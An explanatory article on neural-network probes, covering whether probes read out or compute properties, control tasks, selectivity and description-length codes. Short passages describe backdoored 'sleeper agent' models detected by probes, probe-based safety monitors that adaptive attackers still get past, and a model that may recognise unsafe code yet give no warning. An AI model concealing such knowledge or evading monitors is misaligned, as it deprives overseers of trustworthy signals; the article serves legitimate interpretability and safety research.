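# Whether a Probe Reads Out Information or Computes It

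## What is a probe, and why is its success ambiguous?

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of an input from the numbers inside a neural network while the network processes that input. Researchers use probes to study what a network represents, such as the part of speech of each word in a sentence or whether a request to a chatbot is part of a cyberattack. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it did not see in training, the numbers carry information about that property. But a high score doesn't show whether the network computed the property and the probe only reads it out, or whether the network stored other information from which the probe learned to compute the property.

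### Activations and frozen networks

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*). A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. All the activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, or vector, *h*. This vector, taken as a description of the input, is called a representation. In a language model, each layer produces one such vector for every token, which is a word or piece of a word in the text.

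To train a probe, the experimenter collects inputs, gives each a label such as "noun" or "verb", runs the inputs through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The experimenter then trains the probe to predict the labels from some of these activations. This training adjusts the probe's parameters but not the network's weights, so researchers call the network frozen. Finally, the experimenter scores the probe on the remaining examples, which are called held-out examples.

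Probes are usually scored by accuracy or cross-entropy. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the probe's most probable label is correct. Cross-entropy also takes the probe's confidence into account. If the probe gives probability *p* to the correct label, the loss on that example is −log₂ *p* bits, and the cross-entropy is the average loss. The loss is 1 bit when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 50%, about 0.014 bits at 99%, and more than 6.6 bits at 1%. Training normally minimizes cross-entropy, even when the published result is an accuracy.

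### Linear and multilayer probes

The simplest common design is the linear probe:

probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *c*)

Here the probe learns *W*, a table of weights, and *c*, a list of biases. The sum *Wh* + *c* gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, this is logistic regression. A linear probe can only divide the space of activations with flat boundaries.

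A multilayer probe, usually called an MLP probe after "multilayer perceptron", puts a layer of its own units in between:

probabilities = softmax(*W*₂ relu(*W*₁*h* + *c*₁) + *c*₂)

An MLP probe is itself a small neural network. Its hidden units let it combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can, and a second hidden layer adds more such combinations.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied linear probes to image classifiers at about the same time as other researchers began using them on language. They attached a probe to each of many layers and trained it to predict the same classes as the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer measured.

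That result seems odd because a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio explained that probes measure how convenient information is to use, not how much of it there is. They compared a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of raw data. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape. The last step of an image classifier is a linear classifier, so a linear probe at an earlier layer measures how far the network has already arranged its activations for that step.

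### Thermometers and craftspeople

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The comparison rests partly on the fact that no training signal flows from the probe back into the network, so probing does not change the network. It also rests on the fact that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, so the result does not depend on a lucky initialization. Fitting an MLP probe is not convex, which is one reason Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use MLP probes.

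Unlike a thermometer, a probe has to learn from labelled examples what it measures. Some details of the same paper already weaken the comparison. In the early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, a single probe would have needed several gigabytes of parameters, more than the whole network. The experimenters had to give it fewer activations, partly because they feared that a probe with too many inputs would overfit and its readings would be meaningless. They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were random. The probes' error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers. The random layers happened to transform the images in a useful way, but only the probes had learned, from their labels, to tell the digits apart.

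*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) centers on this question. Hewitt and Liang studied probes on ELMo, a language model, and gave two possible explanations for why a probe might identify parts of speech accurately. Either the representation encodes parts of speech, or the probe has learned to tag them itself. The second explanation is always possible in the limit, because if the activations preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, just as it could from the raw text. Hewitt and Liang therefore compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, since a craftsperson's results depend on both materials and skill. To measure a probe's skill, they used selectivity, which compares its accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a task with random labels.

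Hewitt and Liang's error analysis gives a possible example of a probe's skill. The MLP probe often tagged "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP probe picked up separate signals from the activations, one for a plural ending and one for a proper name, and combined them into the wrong tag itself.

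Researchers first noticed this ambiguity in older models, and it remains in newer ones. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls it the attribution problem, and *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) describes a probe's performance as a joint result of the representation and the observer fitted to it. Both try to avoid the ambiguity by using instruments that are not trained on the property in question. This removes one source of doubt, but researchers still have to choose the instrument and work out which of its readings corresponds to the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that a complex probe may show only that a property is computable *from* the representation, which is a weaker claim than that the property is encoded *in* it.

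Whether the network uses the information it has encoded is a separate question. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may therefore read out a stored answer that plays no part in the network's behaviour.

### A minimal example

The two explanations are easiest to compare in a small example. Let *a* and *b* be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is *y* = *a* XOR *b* ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Suppose that, at the layer under study, network A stores the pair (*a*, *b*) and network B stores the triple (*a*, *b*, *a* XOR *b*). Network B has already computed the label, while network A, at this layer, has only the two bits needed to compute it.

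A linear probe trained on A's activations predicts *y* = 1 with a probability that depends on the sum *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*. The prediction should rise with *a* when *b* is 0 and fall with *a* when *b* is 1, but a linear model has a single weight for *a* and cannot do both. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, shows that a linear model minimizing squared error ends up with both weights at 0 and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Logistic regression also gives zero weights and a prediction of 0.5. The gradients from the four cases cancel at that point, and because the problem is convex, no other solution is better. The probe's loss is therefore 1 bit per example, the same as it would be without the activations.

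The result is slightly different if we measure accuracy. The rule "predict 1 if *a* + *b* is greater than ½" gets three of the four cases right and fails only when both bits are 1. No straight line gets all four. The sum *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* would have to be positive at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is impossible because the values in each pair add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. An experimenter who searched directly for the best threshold on A's activations would report 75% and might take this for a partial representation of XOR, when it is in fact a complete representation of OR, which agrees with XOR in three of the four cases.

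An MLP probe with two ReLU units solves the problem. Its units compute relu(*a* + *b*) and relu(*a* + *b* − 1), and its output is the first minus twice the second:

| *a* | *b* | relu(*a* + *b*) | relu(*a* + *b* − 1) | First minus twice second | *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden units map both cases with label 1 to the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the other two points. Subtracting ½ from the output, multiplying by 10 and applying the logistic function gives the probability that the label is 1. The probe then assigns the correct label a probability of about 99.3% in every case, for a log loss of about 0.01 bits.

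On network B, a linear probe needs one weight. It takes the third activation, subtracts ½, multiplies by 10 and applies the logistic function. It gives the same probability as the MLP probe on A in every case, so its accuracy and cross-entropy are also the same, and we can't tell from the scores alone which network did the computing. The probes differ in their internal workings, and several of the tests that researchers have proposed measure those workings.

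Held-out data can expose a probe that has memorized its training examples, but it doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a probe that has learned XOR works just as well on new examples. Mutual information doesn't resolve it either. It is one bit in both networks, since an observer with unlimited computation could determine *y* with certainty from the activations of either. An MLP probe on network B would also be ambiguous, because it could use the third activation or compute the answer from the first two and make the same predictions.

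The verdict also applies only to the layer being probed. Suppose network A's next layer contains the two ReLU units from the table. A linear probe then fails at the first layer and succeeds perfectly at the second, because the second layer has done the computation that the MLP probe did.

### When the difference matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of its Gemini models. The probes are trained as described above, using prompts with yes-or-no labels, activations from a middle layer and a cross-entropy target. When a new prompt scores above a threshold, the system can step in. The language model produces the activations anyway,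 so a probe adds very little computation, and the best probes matched or beat language models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. Several of these probes first pass every token's activations through an MLP, which may do some of the computing itself. That makes their success weaker evidence that Gemini represents "this is an attack", but it doesn't matter for a filter, which only needs to classify prompts correctly.

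A probe used as a monitor needs to be accurate on the traffic it will meet in use. Kramár and colleagues found that earlier designs, trained on short prompts, failed on long ones. They responded with new designs, more varied training data and tests on kinds of prompt that the training set had not covered. Attackers who adapt to the probe still get through. These are serious problems for a monitor, but developers can find them by counting the probe's errors, without deciding whether the model or the probe recognized the attack.

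*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also judges probes by their practical performance. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. On Llama-3.3-70B, they performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the compute. With 1% of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases on for further checking.

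The situation is different when someone uses a probe to infer what a model has worked out or believes. Suppose a language model writes a program with a security hole, and a probe on its activations accurately predicts the hole. If the model had represented the flaw as a security hole, it delivered code that it had in some sense recognized as unsafe, and we would want to know why it gave no warning. If the activations held only the details of the code and the probe learned to detect holes from them, the model may have missed the problem. The first case suggests possible concealment and the second a lack of skill, and they call for different remedies. The same doubt applies to any reporter, a model trained to answer questions from another model's activations.

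In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They built the probe from the difference in activations between pairs of generic exchanges, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. Although these pairs included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, the probe ranked a prompt with the trigger above one without it more than 99% of the time. The probe therefore works as a detector for these models, but its accuracy doesn't show that they recognized their own behaviour as dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to the large difference between the two groups of activations, which stay separate when projected onto many different directions. A direction derived from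 a question about danger could then separate the groups even if the model had no representation of danger at that point.

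## How do control tasks show that a probe has learned the task itself?

An experimenter can test how much a probe can do by itself by training the same kind of probe on the activations of an untrained network, with the same architecture and random initial weights. If the probe does almost as well there as on the trained network, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that training taught the network anything about the property.

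### Random networks as a baseline

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison with LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a memory of what came before. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and next-word prediction, and left one untrained with random weights. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to tag parts of speech. The probe reached 97.0% accuracy on the best trained network and 93.8% on the random one. A table that gives each word its most common tag scores 89.9%, so even the random network gave the probe information beyond the word itself. Earlier studies had taken accurate tagging as a sign that networks learn grammar in training, but the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one.

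Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing. An LSTM with random weights still mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's activations, so a probe with enough labelled sentences can memorize which combinations of words go with which tag. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, accuracy on the random network fell to 74.5%, below the lookup table's 81.8%, while accuracy on the best trained network was still 94.8%. They also trained probes to name a word a few places away from the current one, and these probes did better on the random network than on any trained network. The trained networks gave the probe less access to the neighbouring words but led to better tagging, so they must have supplied something other than the identity of those words.

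Researchers still use this baseline, with mixed results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe for telling true statements from false ones all had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same architecture with random weights. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested probes that classify the sentiment of sentences from the activations of the language model BERT. These probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but did not do significantly better than probes on randomized copies of BERT at any layer.

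Even a clear gap between the trained and random networks doesn't show whether the network or the probe did the computing. Suppose a trained network stores two bits *a* and *b* in an easily readable form, and a random network mixes them with everything else. A probe that computes *a* XOR *b* could then succeed on the trained network and fail on the random one, although neither network has computed XOR. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* also points out that the random-network baseline measures what accuracy was available before training, but doesn't directly measure how many decisions the probe can make on its own.

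### One random tag per word

To measure that ability, Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and changed the labels. Their construction depends on the difference between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, which is one occurrence of that word in a text. For part-of-speech tagging it works as follows:

1. Take the set of 45 tags from the real task.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word type. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so each label is about as common as before.
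3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence, in both the training data and the held-out data.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on the held-out sentences.

If the draw makes "run" an adjective, then "run" is tagged as an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run home". Knowing English doesn't help predict these tags, and the network cannot have learned them in advance, because they did not exist until the experimenter drew them. But since each word keeps its tag, a probe that recognizes "run" in the activations and remembers its tag will also be right in new sentences. The best possible accuracy is the share of held-out tokens whose word type appeared in the training data, plus some guesses on the rest that are right by chance.

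*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the ideal solution to a control task needs no learned parameters, only a table that returns a word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. The paper counts this against control tasks, since a word in real English can have more than one tag ("love" can be a noun or a verb), and proposes control functions as a baseline instead. The observation also shows that control accuracy measures how well a probe can build a lookup table from activations.

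Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

### What Hewitt and Liang found in ELMo

These are the results for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
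| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but more than 20 points more accurate on the control task. Its small advantage on real tags could therefore easily come from its greater capacity to memorize. The linear probe also learned most of the random tags, so memorization could explain some of its accuracy on real tags too.

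A selectivity of 4.5 shows that the MLP could have reached its score largely by memorizing words, but not that it did. If ELMo had stored a ready-made tag for every token, a large MLP could have used that tag on the real task and still have memorized random tags on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of limiting their probes. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on the real task but lowered its accuracy on the control task by 12 points. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also worked, but only at certain strengths, which an experimenter would have to find by trial. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for part-of-speech tagging, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than a list of arbitrary labels. (Description length measures this need for examples in bits.) Part of the gain is automatic, though,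 because a probe cannot learn the random tags of words that the smaller training set leaves out.

Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden activations to zero at each training step, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It did not make the MLPs more selective at part-of-speech tagging. Experimenters normally use methods like dropout to narrow the gap between accuracy on training data and on held-out data. A probe that has memorized word types has little such gap, because the same words appear in the held-out sentences with the same labels.

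Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges. In the real task, the probe has to find each word's head, the word it grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single table of weights, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. A negative value means only that the MLP learned the random rules better than the grammar. Selectivity therefore depends on how hard the control task is, and values from different tasks are not comparable.

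Dropout did raise the bilinear probe's selectivity, to 16.7. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for the probe without dropout, but its results table does not.) The MLPs were still more accurate than the bilinear probe at the default settings, and Hewitt and Liang think a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. An experimenter who wants that information would have to use a more powerful probe and constrain it.

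Control tasks can also change how layers compare. Several studies had found that probes tag more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. With linear probes, Hewitt and Liang measured accuracies of 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and use it as a clue. According to the blog post, the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better. That caution is right, because the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from lower control accuracy, which would also fall if the network had merely discarded information about the word.

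Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM with random weights, and an MLP probe on the result tagged 97.1% of tokens correctly, against 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the second layer gained anything from training, but the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the random network and 8.8 on the second layer. The probe on the second layer had less access to word identities and did about as well, so it probably relied on something the network had learned.

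### A short rule escapes the control

A probe can compute a property itself by learning a short rule instead of a lookup table, and control tasks do not detect this. To extend the XOR example, imagine a vocabulary of 2²⁰ words, about a million, all equally common. Each word's activations are its own unique 20-bit code. The property to predict is *a* XOR *b*, where *a* and *b* are the first two bits, and the network has not computed it. The earlier MLP probe with two ReLU units can ignore the other 18 bits and get every word right.

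The control task gives each word a random label, 0 or 1. The probe has 45 parameters: 20 weights and a bias for each of its two hidden units, and two weights and a bias for the output. With 32 bits per parameter, there are at most 2¹⁴⁴⁰ different probes. Any one of them will match about half of the million random labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on deviations from an average, the probability that it matches more than 53% is below 2⁻²⁵⁹⁰. Multiplying by the number of probes shows that the probability that any of them does so is below 2⁻¹¹⁵⁰. The probe's accuracy is 100% on the real task and almost certainly at most 53% on the control task, so its selectivity is at least 47 points.

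Now suppose the network has computed XOR and stores the result as a twenty-first bit. A linear probe can get every word right using only that bit. It has 22 parameters, so it cannot memorize a million random labels either, and its selectivity is also at least 47 points. The control task gives practically the same result whether the network or the probe has computed XOR.

High selectivity does not rule out the possibility that the probe has learned a compact computation. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which would follow if memorization were the only alternative. Computation by the probe is the main concern for some properties, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes could recover the correct answer even when the language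 model gave a wrong one. The model might have represented the right answer and failed to output it, or the probes might have learned to compute the answer from operands in the activations.

Random labels would not decide between these explanations, because a probe that cannot memorize them might still learn the rules of arithmetic. The paper instead argues that a probe capable of the arithmetic should succeed wherever the operands are available. It concludes that the probes most plausibly did something in between, refining partial and noisy information about the result that was already in the activations.

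### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and random networks lead to opposite conclusions. They did without a separate probe. For part-of-speech tagging, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors, placed it before the input, and let the language model GPT-2 produce the tag as its next token. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed. They compared this method with ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

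| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Always guessing the most common tag scores 12.58% on the real task. The prefix scored barely higher than that on the random network, which suggests that the prefix itself contributes very little. But it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, because it learned 74.48% of the random tags on the trained network.

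Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that, because a control task's labels are random, any accuracy on it must be due to the probe alone. The last column of the table shows that this accuracy also depends heavily on which network the probe is attached to. The probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's random tag, and some networks make words much easier to recognize than others. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on this, since the same linear probe memorized more from one layer than from the other.

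The prefix's failure with a random network is only weak evidence that it can't learn the task itself with a trained one, though. A prefix works by steering the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network keeps the prefix from learning how. With the trained network, the prefix memorized about three quarters of the random tags.

### Fitting the control to the suspected shortcut

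Giving each word a random tag tests for only one shortcut, where the probe recognizes the word and recalls its label. This control suits properties of individual words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) uses it for part-of-speech tagging in six languages, and selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo. The paper uses random networks instead for news topics, which belong to a whole text, and for names, which can span several words.

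The control is also hard to interpret when the real task is close to a lookup. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and near zero for the base form, although linear probes in the early layers got 80% to 100% of the base forms right in English. Li and Subramani conclude that most of this accuracy comes from surface correlations. But a word's spelling nearly determines its base form, so a lookup table also solves the real task well. We should therefore expect low selectivity whether or not the network has stored the base form.

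*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of characters in a word, rejects control tasks for its purpose. Instead, it splits the data so that no word appears in both the training and test sets. Memorizing words therefore doesn't help the probe on the test, but the probe could still learn to count characters from information about the spelling.

Other recent papers shuffle labels among individual examples, which is a much weaker test. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models were correct in 69% to 91% of cases on a three-class task, and shuffling the labels lowered the average to 33.2%, which is chance. But any probe trained on shuffled labels, however powerful, must score about chance on new examples, because the labels are unrelated to the inputs. This control can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not how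 much the probe can memorize. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used it in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* for probes that predict whether two countries share a border. Control accuracy was about 50%, so the reported selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 only show how far the probes scored above chance.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) takes a control of this sort as evidence for a stronger conclusion, that its probe reads out information and does no separate computation. The probe combines activations from many tokens to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question. It was right 87.98% of the time, against 31.85% for a linear probe, and with random labels it did no better than chance. But a probe that had learned to work out the answer from the activations would also score at chance with random labels.

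A good control preserves the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. If the wording of a text might give the label away, the experimenter can train a classifier on the text alone, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does with short sequences of characters. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) were concerned that position might be a shortcut. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 tasks, both directly and with step-by-step reasoning. They then copied single activation vectors from the reasoning run into the direct run and recorded whether the model answered correctly. A linear probe trained on these vectors predicted whether the model would answer correctly after the copy, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

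Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might score well just by estimating how far along a vector is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Probes trained on this control reached a mean AUROC of about 0.62 for LLaMA and 0.60 for Qwen, for selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed. Probes trained on this control reached only 0.55 and 0.53, with mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263.

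Within-position selectivity was positive for both models on all 25 tasks, though Qwen's probe for causal judgement questions scored barely above chance, with a selectivity of only 0.042. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success on most tasks. The probes could still be using other shortcuts, since a probe that recognized easy questions, for example, would do well on the real labels and badly on both controls.

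None of these controls tests whether the probe has learned a rule. Testing that requires new labels that follow a different rule, one that is just as simple but that the network did not need to compute. Jin and Rinard (2023) devised such a test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a language model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program was preceded by five examples of the grid before and after the program had run, with none of the stages in between. As the trained model generated new programs, probes on its activations predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command.

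The model might have been keeping track of the robot, or it might have stored only the starting grids and the list of commands, which the probe then learned to carry out. To find out which, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one version, they swapped "turn left" and "turn right", ran the same programs under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict the new outcomes from the original activations. If the activations held only the grids and commands, the new rules should have been as easy for the probes to learn as the old ones.

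Accuracy fell with the new probes, from 63.2% to 57.3% for linear probes, from 79.1% to 76.7% for MLPs with one hidden layer, and from 82.3% to 80.6% for MLPs with two. It fell further, to 53.1%, 66.7% and 76.1%, in a second version that changed the meaning of all five commands. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the robot's state and that a stored list of commands cannot account for the results.

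The swap of left and right is the cleaner comparison, because the second version may be harder for any probe, whatever the network has stored. Every command in that version moves or turns the robot, while two of the five original commands only pick up or put down markers. With the swap alone, the drop shrinks from 5.9 points for the linear probe to 1.7 for the largest MLP. The largest MLP was therefore almost as good at predicting states that there was no reason for the model to compute. It did this either by carrying out the commands itself or by converting the states that the model had stored.

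## How does description length measure the work a probe has to do?

While control tasks measure how well a probe can memorize, description length measures how many bits of information it takes to get from the activations to the labels, including the information in the probe itself. It comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarize the principle as the claim that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. A simple rule with a few exceptions can therefore be better than a complicated rule that fits perfectly, if listing the exceptions takes fewer bits than stating the complications.

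*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applies this principle to probes. In its setup, Alice has the activations and labels for *n* examples, while Bob has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

### The cost of the labels

Suppose first that Alice and Bob already have the same trained probe. For each example, the probe gives every possible label a probability, and they can use short strings of bits for probable labels and long strings for improbable ones. If one label has the string 0, no other label's string may begin with 0, or Bob could not tell where one label ends and the next begins. A string of length ℓ therefore uses up a share 2^−ℓ of all possible strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities obey the same limit, so Alice can give a label with probability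 *p* a string of about −log₂ *p* bits. Coding the whole sequence together keeps the total rounding error to at most one bit, so the labels cost

data cost = −∑ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

where *h*ᵢ stands for the activations of example *i* and *y*ᵢ for its label. This is the sum of the probe's cross-entropy losses. Training a probe to lower its cross-entropy is the same as training it to shorten Alice's message.

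Without a probe, Alice could send each of the *n* labels in log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels, for a total of *n* log₂ *K* bits. Voita and Titov call this the uniform code and use it as the reference for compression. Compared with a code that uses only the label frequencies, no probe can save more bits per label, on average, than the mutual information between activations and labels.

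The data codelength alone does not distinguish the two networks in the XOR example, because their probes have the same loss. But Bob does not start with the trained probe, so Alice also has to get it to him.

### Sending the probe's weights

The most direct method is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the weights first and then the labels. Weights are real numbers, so she and Bob must agree on a precision ε and on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights that they fix before seeing any labels. Sending a set of *m* weights θ then takes −log₂(α(θ)ε^*m*) bits. The code wastes bits on neural networks because it sends every weight at the same precision, even those that barely affect the predictions.

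The variational code avoids this by replacing fixed weights with a distribution β that records how precisely each weight needs to be known. Its length is

variational codelength = KL(β ‖ α) − E[∑ log₂ *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) over weights θ drawn from β. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to describe the data, where the expectation E is over the same draws.

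Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β matches the prior for a weight, that weight takes no bits to encode, but its value is then random, so this works only for weights that don't matter. If β is instead centred on 1, the weight takes about 3.3 bits with a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 6.6 bits with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training minimizes the whole sum, so it increases a weight's precision only where this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing units, so training also prunes the probe.

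### Sending the labels in blocks

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends Bob the probe's weights. They agree beforehand on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure. They divide the labels into blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S = *n*.

1. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code.
2. Both train the probe on all the labels sent so far. Because they follow the same procedure, they end up with the same probe.
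3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses it to decode the block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total length is

online codelength = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − ∑ log₂ *p*_θₛ(labels *t*ₛ + 1 to *t*ₛ₊₁ | their activations)

where the sum runs over *s* = 1, …, *S* − 1 and θₛ are the weights learned from the first *t*ₛ labels. Alice pays for the probe indirectly, through the poor predictions it makes while it has seen few examples.

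Here is an invented case with 1,000 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 10, 90 and 900. In the easy representation the probe learns quickly, and in the hard one slowly:

| Labels | Probe trained on | Easy: bits per label | Easy: cost | Hard: bits per label | Hard: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–100 | first 10 | 0.8 | 72 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 101–1,000 | first 100 | 0.2 | 180 | 0.5 | 450 |
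| Total | | | 262 | | 550 |

Sending the labels uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. Alice never uses the probe trained on all 1,000 labels to send anything, so that probe might be equally accurate on both representations even though the codes differ in length. Suppose its loss is 0.1 bits per label in both cases. Voita and Titov treat the final probe's total loss as the part of the online code that describes the data, and the rest as the part that describes the probe. The data then take 100 bits in each case, and the probe takes 162 bits for the easy representation and 450 for the hard one.

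### What the codes show for ELMo

Voita and Titov took over the part-of-speech experiment that Hewitt and Liang had run on ELMo, including the control task with one random tag per word. Their main probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real task first and the control task second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
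|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The uniform code would need more than 5,000 kilobits for these roughly 950,000 labels. On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the online code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. The probe needed many examples to reach its high accuracy on the random tags.

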